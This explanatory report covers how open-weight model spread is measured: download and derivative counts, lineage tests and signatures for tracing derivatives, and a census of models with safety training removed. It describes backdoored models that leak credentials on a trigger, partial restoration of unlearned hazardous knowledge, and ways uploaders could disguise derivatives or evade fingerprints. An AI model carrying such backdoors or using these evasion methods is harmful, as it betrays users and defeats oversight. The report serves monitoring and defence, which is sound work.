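Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March 2026, nearly twice as many as Meta's Llama models. Small models account for much of this total. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the tracked models from Zhipu AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, NVIDIA and OpenAI combined. Qwen models were also the base for 69% of new derivatives that month.

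Lambert and Brand find that DeepSeek leads on OpenRouter in token share, the share of all the text that open models processed on the service. Their data cover the ten most-used open models each month.

| Measure | Leader | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative downloads, March 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | Qwen, 942 million | Llama, 476 million |
| New derivatives, February 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | Qwen, 69% | Llama, 11% |
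| Downloads of models above 250 billion parameters (Lambert and Brand) | DeepSeek, 47% | |
| OpenRouter token share, January 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | DeepSeek, 31% | Xiaomi, 27% |
| Downloads of models created August 2024 to August 2025, one per user per day (Longpre and colleagues) | lmstudio-community, 16% | DeepSeek, 10%; Qwen, 5% |

The last row shows that a download ranking depends on how downloads are counted. Longpre and colleagues used downloads from the same hub, but they counted each user once a day, ignored older models and included image and speech models. In their data, DeepSeek had about twice Qwen's share. The leader, lmstudio-community, is a group that repackages other developers' models.

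Lambert and Brand say that all available usage data correlate strongly with downloads. OpenRouter data show the same shift between the United States and China as downloads do, but the two measures diverge for individual developers. Llama's share of OpenRouter tokens fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August, meaning no Llama model was in the monthly top ten, yet Llama remained second in cumulative downloads and kept about a tenth of new derivatives. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, reached 27% of tokens in January 2026 without a matching rise in downloads.

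OpenRouter's data cover heavy use of large models by paying customers, which is roughly the use that download counts miss. The data exclude private copies and traffic that goes directly to a hosting company. Longpre and colleagues considered using the data but decided against it because OpenRouter's choice of models and customer base are limited and its figures overrepresent models that are unavailable through other APIs. Download counts at least include an attacker's download of the weights, though only as one request among millions.

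### Declared derivatives and family trees

When people upload a derivative to Hugging Face, they can name its parent in the base-model metadata tag. The tag can also give the type of derivative, such as a fine-tune or a quantised copy. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the metadata of 1.86 million models and used these tags to draw family trees linking each parent to the models made from it.

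One family tree starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Granite 3.1 has 18 direct children, of which five are fine-tunes and 13 are quantised copies. The other 128 models all descend from two of the fine-tunes, so counting only direct derivatives would miss 88% of Granite 3.1's descendants.

Trees like this give testers a population to sample from. Qwen had 151,448 derivatives in the August count. If testers sampled 300 at random and found none dangerous, up to about 1,500 of the full set could still be dangerous, at the 95% confidence level given by the rule of three. Testers would struggle to pick out the derivatives more likely to be dangerous, because uploaders often leave out the information needed. Laufer and colleagues found that only 67% of models had a model card, the document that describes what a model is for and how its maker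 trained it. Cards further down the family tree were also shorter and more often used templates and automatically generated text.

Tags are also incomplete. Bhandari, Chen and Gao identified fine-tuned models by their tags and names in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025), and warn that they probably missed some because of inconsistent labelling. Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to record how models derived from each other, because Hugging Face's metadata often lacks this information. They had the resources to do this for only 2,875 of the most downloaded models. Finding derivatives whose uploaders omit or falsify the tag requires comparing the models themselves.

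Even a correct tag records only descent through copied weights. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training a Qwen model on the outputs of its own R1 model. The tag can name Qwen as the parent but not R1, because the model contains no weights copied from R1. Lambert and Brand's May 2026 snapshot lists 24.7 million downloads for this model, almost exactly as many as for R1 itself.

How many derivatives Qwen has depends on who is counting:

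| Source and date | Qwen derivatives | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, March 2026 | More than 113,000 | Models derived from the Qwen family |
| Hugging Face, March 2026 | More than 200,000 | Every model that carries a Qwen tag |
| Hugging Face, August 2026 | 151,448 | Qwen-based models on the hub |
| Alibaba, August 2026 | More than 300,000 | Derivatives from the Qwen "ecosystem" |

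The two Hugging Face figures of 113,000 and 151,448 are reasonably consistent. According to Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, they would have added roughly 30,000 in the five months between the two counts. Alibaba's figure is about twice Hugging Face's for the same month, but it may use a different definition or include other hubs.

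Most of these derivatives are adapters. In the dataset *hf derivatives monthly*, adapters make up 94,320 of 134,553 Qwen derivatives, or 70%. The dataset lists no merged models for any of its 20 organisations, but Laufer and colleagues found merges in the family trees, so it must classify them some other way or leave them out. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, ranks third with 38,823 derivatives, nearly all of them adapters. Many adapters for image models add a particular artistic style, and a large family can consist mostly of these.

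### Intermediaries and the question of credit

Longpre and colleagues describe a layer of developers between the company that trains a model and the people who run it. Groups such as lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community convert models into more convenient formats, often quantised ones. Together they accounted for more than 22% of downloads in the year to August 2025. Downloads of their copies don't appear in the original developer's download count or paid logs. If the developer deletes its repository, the copies stay up until the intermediaries or the hub remove them.

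For this reason, Longpre and colleagues sometimes pass credit for a download back to the base model, a rule they call recursive model attribution. Suppose a base model has 1,000 downloads, a quantised copy has 3,000, and a fine-tune of the quantised copy has 500 (invented numbers). With credit passed back, the base model has 4,500 downloads instead of 1,000. Longpre and colleagues regard both counts as valid. For monitoring an inability claim, 4,500 is more useful because all three models come from the same weights. But the calculation needs a correct record of every link, and a missing tag in the middle of the chain drops every model below it from the count.

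Some developers of open-weight models learn who their users are by requiring people to accept conditions or share personal information before downloading. Longpre and colleagues found that these gated models accounted for 3.6% of downloads in 2025, and only a third of those downloads were of models that required personal information. Almost 99% of downloads therefore required no personal information, and people can avoid the requirement if someone uploads an ungated copy to another account.

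### What the filters throw away

Researchers have good reason to filter hub data, because spam is common. Lambert and Brand attribute an odd jump in derivatives in June 2024 to spam that got past their filters. But researchers built these filters to study popularity, so the filters can exclude dangerous models that aren't popular.

| Count | What it leaves out | What a monitor could miss |
|---|---|---|
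| Lambert and Brand, derivatives | Models with five or fewer downloads | A new dangerous derivative that few people have found |
| Lambert and Brand, derivatives | Compressed copies for local use, in formats such as GGUF | The versions that run on cheap hardware |
| Lambert and Brand, derivatives | Models whose declared parent is not on the tracked list | A fine-tune of somebody else's fine-tune |
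| Lambert and Brand, downloads before August 2025 | Unusual daily spikes | A sudden rush to an old model |
| Longpre and colleagues | Models with fewer than 200 downloads | Over half of all models on the hub |
| Longpre and colleagues, one-year window | Downloads of a model more than a year old | People returning to old weights with new methods |

Lambert and Brand exclude compressed copies because they are especially common for small, popular models and would swamp the count of fine-tunes. That is sensible for measuring who builds on whom. But the copies are part of the evidence on any inability claim that assumes attackers lack expensive hardware, and they include compressed versions of models with their safety training removed.

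Longpre and colleagues removed about a million rarely downloaded models, which made up only 2.4% of total downloads. Bhandari and colleagues found an even more lopsided distribution, in which 249 of 714,018 models had 80% of all downloads. A researcher who wants to describe typical use can ignore the other models, but a newly released specialist tool would be among them.

Figures for download concentration also need checking. Hugging Face's March 2026 report attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most downloaded models. Longpre and colleagues report the same percentage for 2,875 models, which they chose by taking the top 200 in each of 265 weeks. Hugging Face's report draws on their paper, so the figure of 200 looks like a mistake.

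### Can anyone forecast the spread?

A developer deciding whether to publish would like to know in advance how far a model will spread. Bhandari and colleagues tried to predict this with a formula from research on how scientific papers collect citations:

*c(t) = m × (e^(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)) − 1)*

Here c(t) is the number of fine-tuned models t months after release, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as time passes. The parameter μ sets how soon people take the model up, σ sets how long interest lasts, and λ is the model's attractiveness relative to others. Bhandari and colleagues fix m at 1, so the family levels off at e^λ − 1 models. That is about 1,100 models when λ = 7 and about 3,000 when λ = 8, so a small error in λ changes the forecast a lot.

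The curve fitted most models reasonably well, but for some the fitting procedure returned absurd values, with λ in the hundreds of thousands or more. The same method, applied to 20 days of download data for DeepSeek-R1, predicted 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. Lambert and Brand's snapshot, taken 16 months after R1's release, shows 24.8 million. The forecast was more than 50 times too high, and no plausible problem with the counter could explain a miss of that size.

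### Spread and attention

Download counts still help in judging how much reassurance to take from a year without alarms, because detection is more likely when thousands of people experiment with a model. But ten million downloads could come from many people experimenting or from a few busy test servers, and the public counter doesn't distinguish between them. Fine-tunes are slightly better evidence because somebody had to train each one, though few of those people are looking for the capability in question.

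Hugging Face's March report puts the average period of engagement with an open model at about six weeks, with the peak almost immediately after release. Better elicitation methods keep arriving long after that, when fewer people are looking at the old weights. A lack of reported problems is therefore most informative in a model's first months, when people have also had the least time to improve on the developer's tests.

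Download counts do not reliably show when people have found a dangerous new use for a model. If someone published a way to make a two-year-old model write working attack code, downloads might jump, but they would jump in the same way if a popular piece of software adopted the model for its tests. The capability could also spread without changing the count, because people who already had the weights would not need to download them again.

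None of these figures measures what a model can do. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data was a program that detects explicit images. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's August report, reports that models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and that no model from 2026 was in the top 25. These rankings might not change if a claim that a large model lacks some ability turned out to be false. They can help a tester identify which models have spread widely enough to be worth testing, and the declared trees can supply candidates, but the models still have to be tested.

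## Tests for undeclared derivatives and distilled copies

In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) counted more than 1.5 million models on Hugging Face and found that fewer than 30% have a declared parent model. Some of the rest are base models with no parent, but many are derivatives whose uploaders left the parent field blank. A few uploaders have a motive for this, such as a licence they don't want to follow.

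A lineage test uses a model's weights or outputs to determine whether it descends from another model. Testers checking an inability claim can use it to find derivatives that the tags miss, and to check suspicious models that appear under new names. If someone sells a capable hacking model and a lineage test ties it to the published weights, the claim about those weights should be re-examined. If the test finds no tie, the hacking model probably derives from someone else's model.

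### Measuring the distance between weights

Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually moves them only a little. Two models that developers train separately end up far apart, even if they share an architecture. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, use this to rebuild family trees without any metadata. Their distance between models u and v is the average, over the L layers, of the Euclidean distance between the two models' weights in that layer:

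*d(u, v) = (1/L) × Σ ‖uₗ − vₗ‖*

In a tree of 21 models with a known history, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of parent–child steps between two models.

Here is the method on four invented models, each with a single layer of four weights.

| Model | Weights | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, −1.0, 0.5, 3.0 | 1.59 |
| B | 2.1, −1.0, 0.5, 2.8 | 1.54 |
| C | 2.1, −0.7, 0.5, 2.8 | 1.45 |
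| D | −1.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0.2 | not needed |

A and B differ by 0.1 in the first weight and 0.2 in the last, so the distance between them is √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22. The other distances work the same way.

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0.37 | 5.18 |
| B | | 0.30 | 5.14 |
| C | | | 4.97 |

D is at least 13 times as far from A, B and C as they are from each other, so it belongs to a different family. Among those three, the shortest distances link A to B and B to C, which puts B in the middle.

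The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which came first. To work out the order, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen use the kurtosis of a model's weights, which measures how much of their spread comes from extreme values (the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance). They found that kurtosis rises while a model trains on broad, general data and falls almost steadily while it trains on a narrow task. If B and C came from narrow fine-tuning, the model with the highest kurtosis is the ancestor, and the family runs from A to B to C. If the later training was broad, the order reverses. The method therefore requires knowing which kind of training took place.

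For larger collections, the algorithm first sorts the models into families by distance. Within each family, it looks for the tree with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for each link that goes against the kurtosis order. For adapters, the distance is based on the rank of the difference between two models' weight matrices, which is the number of independent directions in which that difference acts. A low rank indicates that the models are closely related. An adapter of rank r changes each weight matrix by a matrix of rank at most r, so adapters of ranks 8 and 16 on the same base differ by a matrix of rank at most 24.

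Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen tested this mainly on image-recognition models, in groups of 105 with five unrelated roots and one shared architecture. The algorithm placed all the links correctly when the models used adapters of varying rank, 94% when they used full fine-tuning, and 83% when the group mixed fine-tuning with adapters. Accuracy fell by less than 1% when the researchers quantised half the models, and by 4% when they deleted 90% of the weights. These are good results under controlled conditions, since the researchers had built the families themselves and gave the algorithm the number of families.

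Merged models are harder to trace because they have two or more parents, and a tree allows each model only one. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen ran a preliminary experiment on merges and left the full problem for future work.

The method also assumes that uploaders don't try to disguise derivatives. Weight distances work because ordinary fine-tuning keeps the parent's neuron order. Reordering the neurons in a layer, and rearranging their connections to match, moves the weights to different positions without changing the model's outputs. An uploader could do this to make a derivative look unrelated to its parent, although a tester who compared the two models' outputs would still find them nearly identical.

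### Mapping a whole hub

Real hubs are much messier than the test collections. Users re-upload popular models unchanged, publish the same model at several levels of compression, and upload dozens of versions from one round of experiments. Horwitz and colleagues built their "Model Atlas", a map of which models on a hub were derived from which others, partly by using rules based on these habits.

- An exact duplicate or quantised copy goes at the end of a branch. In more than 400,000 documented relationships, 99.41% of quantised models had no children of their own.
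- The earlier upload is the parent. This held for 99.73% of documented parent–child pairs, and it replaces kurtosis as the guide to direction.
- If the models closest in weights are also closest in upload time, they are probably successive snapshots of one training run, and each links to the one before.
- If not, they are probably siblings from one parent with different training settings, and they link to the oldest nearby model.

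The last two rules deal with a weakness of nearest-neighbour matching. Suppose two models each move a distance of 1.0 from their parent. If they move in unrelated directions, they end up about 1.4 apart, and the parent is the nearest neighbour of both. If they move in almost the same direction, they may be only 0.2 apart, and a simple method would mistake one sibling for the other's parent.

Horwitz and colleagues checked the rules on three families in which uploaders had documented each model's parent. The figures are the percentage of models matched to the right parent.

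| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone descends from the most popular parent | 15% | 25% | 37% |
| Distance and kurtosis (the 2024 method) | 33% | 19% | 51% |
| Atlas rules | 79% | 80% | 85% |

About one in five identified parents is still wrong, but this is less of a problem for monitoring, because someone checking whether a model descends from Llama mainly needs the right family, which is easier to find. The bigger problem is that the test set contains only derivatives with documented parents. Uploaders who conceal a model's origin may also modify it in ways rarely seen in documented derivatives, so accuracy on their models is probably below 80%.

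The calculation takes little enough compute to repeat often. Horwitz and colleagues found that comparing as few as 100 neurons per model gave nearly the same accuracy, and that the algorithm then recovers families with thousands of models in seconds. But it can only cover models that someone has uploaded, and they note that companies and laboratories hold many more in private repositories.

The atlas also shows that deleting a model breaks other models' references to it. Of the 33,870 models that others named as a source, 1,612 were no longer on the hub. One of these, Stable Diffusion 1.5 in its original repository, left 3,038 broken references, and Horwitz and colleagues added it back to the atlas by hand. Anyone who withdraws a model for safety reasons should first record its descendants, because deletion makes them harder to trace.

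A family map can also help predict untested models' scores. In a family of 17,500 Mistral-7B models, only 300 had a score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Horwitz and colleagues estimated a model's score by averaging those of its five closest relatives with known scores, and were off by about 3.1 points, compared with 8.5 for a naive guess. This is useful for filling in a catalogue but risky for safety monitoring, because a derivative trained on working exploits would get the average score of its harmless relatives.

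### Reading what a fine-tune learned

Once a tester knows the parent model, they can subtract its weights from the derivative's and examine the difference. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, do this without any of the fine-tuning data. For two weight matrices in each layer, they compute the difference, ΔW, and apply singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate directions and ranks them by size. They treat the 20 largest directions from each ΔW as candidates for what the model learned.

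While the model runs, the method measures how closely the model's internal activity lines up with each direction. It records the range of values that normal inputs produce and flags any input whose value falls outside that range. Zhong and Raghunathan show that with t directions, the share of normal inputs flagged by mistake is at most about 2t/n after n − 1 normal inputs. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1% only after about 256,000 normal inputs, though the actual false-alarm rate may be much lower.

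The method was tested on models with backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model drop its safety training when a certain phrase appears. Across nine set-ups, it detected 93% to 100% of the triggered responses, with false alarms below 1%. It was less consistent on three models that had gone through unlearning, detecting between 36% and 95% of the inputs on topics the models were supposed to have forgotten.

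The differences also show what ordinary developers worked on. In instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Llama and Qwen, Zhong and Raghunathan found directions for solving maths problems, using emoji and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They checked the OLMo findings against its public fine-tuning data. A monitor could try the same on thousands of derivatives and first test those with signs of security or biology training. This would be a new use of the method, which has a record of finding triggers and forgotten topics but not newly added dangerous skills.

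Zhong and Raghunathan partly restored the hazardous knowledge of Zephyr-RMU, a model trained to forget material on biological and cyber threats, by pushing its internal activity along the directions they had found. This gains little for an attacker who already has the original model, which was never trained to forget. But it is more evidence that unlearning can hide knowledge without removing it, so it bears directly on claims that a model lacks a capability.

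The method works best with a base model for comparison. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the decomposition directly to a model's own weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. A derivative with an unknown parent therefore needs a lineage test first.

### Comparing answers

When someone runs a derivative behind a website or an API, a tester has no access to its weights and can only send prompts and compare the answers with those of the suspected parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test.

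One way to test whether a suspect model descends from a candidate parent is to send both models the same random prompts and record how often their answers begin with the same token (a word or piece of a word). The test avoids prompts with an obvious continuation, since nearly every model would complete "To be or not to" in the same way. No fixed rate of agreement proves descent, so the test also measures how often the suspect agrees with control models that are not its ancestors. It declares descent only if the suspect agrees with the candidate parent significantly more often, in the statistical sense, than with each control.

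How many prompts this takes depends on the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suspect gives the same token as the candidate parent on 60% of prompts and the same token as the closest control on 50%. The standard test statistic for comparing two proportions is

*z = (μ − μ_c) / √(2p(1 − p)/T)*

where μ and μ_c are the two agreement rates, p is their average and T is the number of prompts. With 100 prompts, z is 1.4, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, z is 4.5, and chance would produce the gap less than once in 100,000 tries. A smaller gap, 52% against 50%, would need about 3,400 prompts to reach the usual 5% threshold.

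Testing against more controls raises the chance of a fluke, so Nikolić and colleagues tighten the thresholds with a standard correction. With ten controls, the smallest of the ten p-values (the probability of a gap that large if the null hypothesis were true) must be below 0.5%, the next below 0.56%, and so on up to 5% for the largest. This keeps the overall risk of a false finding from sampling luck at 5% or less.

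On two sets of Hugging Face models, more than 600 in all, 90% to 95% of the cases of descent that the test reported were real (precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the real cases (recall). The models had 30 million to 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the large models whose inability claims are most in doubt.

The 5% limit accounts only for luck in the choice of prompts, not for similar answers from models that two companies trained separately on much the same data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that such models can behave more alike than a parent and its actual derivative. Nikolić and colleagues also warn about poorly chosen controls. General-purpose models, for example, are bad controls for a coding model because any two coding models will agree with each other more often than with a general-purpose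 model.

### Inherited mistakes

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests for copying between models by examining the wrong answers they share, as a teacher might with two pupils, because shared correct answers prove little. The method is named after the study of how errors pass from one manuscript to its copies.

One test for undeclared derivatives starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and keeps those the source model gets wrong. It then selects 40 on which the source is confident, gives the same answer when the options are reordered, and disagrees with an unrelated model. The suspect model answers each of the 40 in four option orders, and the test counts how many of the 160 answers match the source's. In one example, a fine-tune of Qwen-2.5-7B matched its parent on 39 of the 40 questions, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched on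 10.

Choosing the questions requires the source model's internal scores for each option. Anyone can compute these scores if its weights are open, so an outsider can run the test without the developer's help. Zhang and colleagues report that preparing the questions took about four and a half minutes and checking a suspect model took 38 seconds.

The table gives the share of related pairs that each test detected when the threshold allowed 1% of unrelated pairs through.

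| How the models received prompts | Stemma | Best rival test |
|---|---|---|
| Each in its recommended format | 87.8% | 19.4% |
| All as plain text | 89.8% | 81.6% |

Most of Stemma's lead in the first row comes from differences in prompt format. Chat models take input in a special layout that base models don't use, and the rival tests failed when the formats differed. With plain text throughout, the lead shrinks to eight points. The first row is still closer to real use, because someone testing an unknown chat service cannot choose the format.

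Both rows are based on 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. One per cent of 672 is about seven pairs, so a few unusual models could shift the threshold and therefore the detection rate.

Even a 1% false positive rate is high for searching a whole hub. If a hub had 100,000 models without a declared parent, and 500 of them descended from the model in question, a test with Stemma's rates would find 439 of the 500 but also flag 995 unrelated models. Only 31% of the flagged models would be descendants. The test is much better suited to checking a single model that someone has other reasons to suspect, or to drawing up a list for a second test.

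Stemma and the agreement test both assume that the uploader has not prepared for them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a derivative to answer MMLU questions differently, and suggest private question sets as a remedy. They also advise against attributing a model to anyone based on a score alone.

### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem of look-alike models by testing for the order of the training examples. Developers normally shuffle the examples at random, so the order is unique to one training run. Language models memorize examples from late in training better than earlier ones. The developer therefore takes a sample of its training examples, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each, and checks whether later examples tend to have higher probabilities.

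The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the developer's training run. If so, the order of the developer's training examples is random with respect to the suspect, and any correlation is due to chance, even if both models trained on the same text. The researchers show this with two Pythia models, which are research models with public training data. One correlated clearly with the order of its own training examples, while its independently trained counterpart had a correlation near zero.

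In all but six of more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the probability of seeing such a correlation by chance was around one in 100 million or less. That is far stronger evidence than a similarity score can give. But the tester needs the exact order of the training data, so for most open-weight models only the developer could run the test.

A variant works on text alone, with no access to the suspect model. The developer repeats the last part of its training run, perhaps 1%, several times with the data in a different order, and checks whether the text is unusually probable under the original model compared with the retrained ones. A few hundred tokens, about a page, are enough. For a very large model even 1% of training is expensive, and a cheaper version that skips the retraining needs several hundred thousand tokens.

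### Marks planted before release

A developer can also build an identifying mark into the weights before publishing them. Casper and colleagues describe two main kinds. One is a fingerprint, a planted behaviour such as a fixed odd reply to a secret phrase; their examples include work by Xu and colleagues from 2024. The other is a faint pattern of noise across the parameters, which the developer can later find by inspecting them. A third technique marks text as the model generates it, but it depends on a special decoding program, which anyone running the weights can replace.

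The evidence on how well marks survive is discouraging. Kuditipudi and colleagues cite work showing that fine-tuning often destroys a base model's watermark, and Casper and colleagues report that surveys still find a trade-off between making marks robust and making them unnoticeable. Merging dilutes a noise pattern predictably. Averaging a marked model with one unmarked relative halves the pattern, and averaging it with three leaves a quarter. Compression adds rounding errors, but a check across millions of weights can in principle average out much of them.

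Marks have other drawbacks. They can't help track models that were released without them. Once the secret phrase is known, an uploader can train the reply away. Zhong and Raghunathan's method for catching backdoor triggers could, in principle, also catch a fingerprint phrase, since a fingerprint is also a hidden response to a trigger. Someone hosting a disguised derivative could then use the method to block the developer's query. They would usually need an unmarked version of the model for comparison, so a developer who plants a mark should avoid publishing the unmarked version.

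A planted mark can help identify a model's origin when it is found, but its absence is very weak evidence that the model came from somewhere else. Inherited mistakes and training order can also help identify the origin, and they require no preparation before release.

### Distilled copies

Weight-based tests cannot detect distillation, because the student model inherits no weights from its teacher. If the two have different architectures, their weight matrices may not even be the same size. A student that starts from another public model will look as if it was derived from that model. A weight comparison would therefore match DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen models to Qwen and miss R1, as the base-model tag does. Horwitz and colleagues call mapping distillation links a largely unexplored challenge.

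A provider that hosts its model can also look for distillation in its own traffic, because distillers have to request large numbers of answers. The developer of an open-weight model does not have this evidence when distillers run the model themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that distillers had used about 24,000 accounts to collect outputs from its hosted Claude models. Outsiders cannot check this against the company's logs, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claim.

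The developer of an open-weight teacher has nothing comparable, because the distiller downloads the weights once and generates the text privately. The distiller can also record the teacher's full probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone. The only traces outside the distiller's own machines may be the original download and, if the distiller publishes it, the student.

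Output-based tests are the remaining option, and it is unclear how well they detect a teacher. Zhang and colleagues include distilled models in Stemma's benchmark, but the 87.8% detection rate pools them with fine-tunes, merges and quantised copies. The test missed 12 of 98 related pairs. If each of the seven model families contained one distilled model, those would account for 14 of the pairs, and a test could miss 12 of the 14, catch every other pair and still reach 87.8%. The overall rate therefore gives almost no assurance about distillation. A test may also credit the wrong ancestor, because a student that began as a Qwen model may keep Qwen's mistakes whichever model taught it later.

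If the training-order test gave a positive result for a student that learned from a teacher's text, the result would be correct, because the student is not independent of the teacher's training run. But the student never saw the original examples, and it is an open question whether a detectable trace of their order survives in it. The version of the test for text looks more promising, because the teacher's developer could test the distiller's generated data set directly if it were published or leaked.

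For an inability claim, an undetected student matters mostly if the claim turns out to be false. The capability may then persist in models that appear in no family tree, so testers who follow the teacher's known descendants will miss them. A dangerous student is weaker evidence that the teacher has the capability than a dangerous fine-tune is, because the student may have learned the skill from another teacher or from its own training data. Like any unverified alarm, it is a reason to test the teacher again.

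### Signatures

Lineage tests give probabilistic results. A cryptographic signature is narrower in scope, but it can show with near certainty whether a file is exactly the one its publisher released. The publisher computes a hash, a short string that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and signs it with a private key. Anyone can then hash their own copy and check the result against the signature with the matching public key.

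Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies that run open-weight models to establish where a model came from before testing what it does, and to record an unsigned model as an open risk. In their joint guidance, as reported in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, they write that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves".

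A valid signature shows that nobody altered the file after signing, but the model may have been dangerous before it was signed. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public data set and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model was run through OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI, it leaked a project's credentials when the trigger appeared. If ProjectDiscovery had signed the altered file and published it under its own name, the signature would have been valid. Only a comparison with Alibaba's original signature or weights would have exposed the change.

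Small changes to a model's weights can have large effects, which is a concern for lineage tests too. Help Net Security also reports that Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor in a model by changing about 0.02% of its parameters. Judged by weight distance, such a model would probably pass for a near-duplicate of its parent, so a tester who skipped near-duplicates to save money would skip it too.

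Signature checks also fail for every fine-tune or quantised copy, harmless or not, because its hash differs from its parent's, and a failed check gives no hint of what the file is. But signatures are very useful when testers disagree. If one team reports that a model can write working exploits and another cannot reproduce the result, matching hashes show that they tested the same file, and the teams can look for the difference in their methods.

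## Counts of models with their safety training removed

Many uploaders of safety-removed models, which have been altered to no longer refuse harmful requests, mention the alteration in the model's name or tags to attract users. These models are therefore often easier to find than derivatives whose uploaders hide or omit the parent model, which lineage tests are used to identify. Several researchers have counted safety-removed models with keyword searches, and their totals differ by thousands.

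### The 10a Labs census

The most detailed count is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. The company searched Hugging Face for repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using 43 keywords that strongly suggest safety removal and 12 that do so only in some contexts, including Chinese and Japanese terms. It also checked everything published by 15 prolific producers. This gave 17,727 candidates, which GPT-5 then sorted.

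| GPT-5's classification | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original safety-removed model | 3,471 |
| Compressed copy of a safety-removed model | 8,164 |
| Merged model | 547 |
| Malicious data set | 178 |
| False positive | 5,367 |

An original is a model whose safety behaviour the uploader deliberately altered. A compressed copy is an existing variant that the uploader only converted into a format for ordinary computers. The figures are counts of repositories, so two uploads of the same weights count twice.

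At least 1,055 accounts produced originals. Of these, 61% published only one, while 22 accounts made 31% of the total.

Producers published about 89 originals a month until October 2025. That November they began using a newly released tool that automates the work, and they averaged about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. They used the tool to make 55.5% of originals in its first month and 54% in the first quarter of 2026. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

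The tool probably caused much of this jump, but other causes may have contributed. If it made 54% of 338 models a month, producers were still making about 155 a month in other ways, up from 89. Some of those may also have been made with the tool, since 21% of originals carry no sign of the technique used. The early months may also be undercounted, because 10a Labs dated repositories by publication but could only find those still on the hub when it searched, and older ones had had more time to disappear.

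Producers mostly work on small models. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on a laptop or a consumer graphics card, make up 41% of the entries. The inability claims most in doubt are rarely about models this small, so a large total doesn't mean that many worrying claims are being challenged.

Models of Chinese origin rose from 1% of new entries in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and have since made up 43% to 51%. 10a Labs attributes the increase to the wide use of Qwen rather than any preference among producers. This fits the wider shift towards Chinese base models that Lambert and Brand found.

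### Copies that outlast a takedown

Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average, but one producer raises that figure. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of its 192 models, more than nine each. Without this producer, the average is 1.9. 10a Labs does not report how many originals have no copies, and those are the ones a takedown could fully remove from the hub.

Most people who publish compressed copies of models with their safety training removed did not do the removal themselves. Only 24% of the producers of these models also publish compressed copies, and 10a Labs saw no sign of coordination between the two groups. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. The largest, with 36%, takes requests from the public and runs a partly automated conversion process. The third-largest seems to convert almost any model, since it has published more than 26,000 others besides its 364 safety-removed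 copies.

The second-largest account, which had published 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs reports that the account's models persist as copies elsewhere, which is plausible because the account republished other people's models and its removal left their repositories untouched. 10a Labs doesn't say how many models survive or who removed the account. Community accounts also published 73 compressed copies of a single safety-removed model, which a commercial AI service had commissioned from a well-known producer.

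If the three largest accounts disappeared, 4,205 copies would be lost and 3,959 would remain, still more than one per original on average. The originals would also remain, and anyone could compress them again. Copies in the separate Ollama registry, which 10a Labs did not include in its total, would be unaffected.

### Applications built on the variants

10a Labs also searched GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, and narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to a model with its safety training removed. General chatbots make up 37% of these applications, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing software make up 16% each.

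10a Labs classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, a category that covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards. It classed the other 75% as "ambiguous" and had no category for harmless applications, although such models have legitimate uses. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) mentions cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. The 25% is also based on what the applications are for, not whether they work. Nine repositories are dedicated malware generators, but a program can be classed as one without producing any malware that runs.

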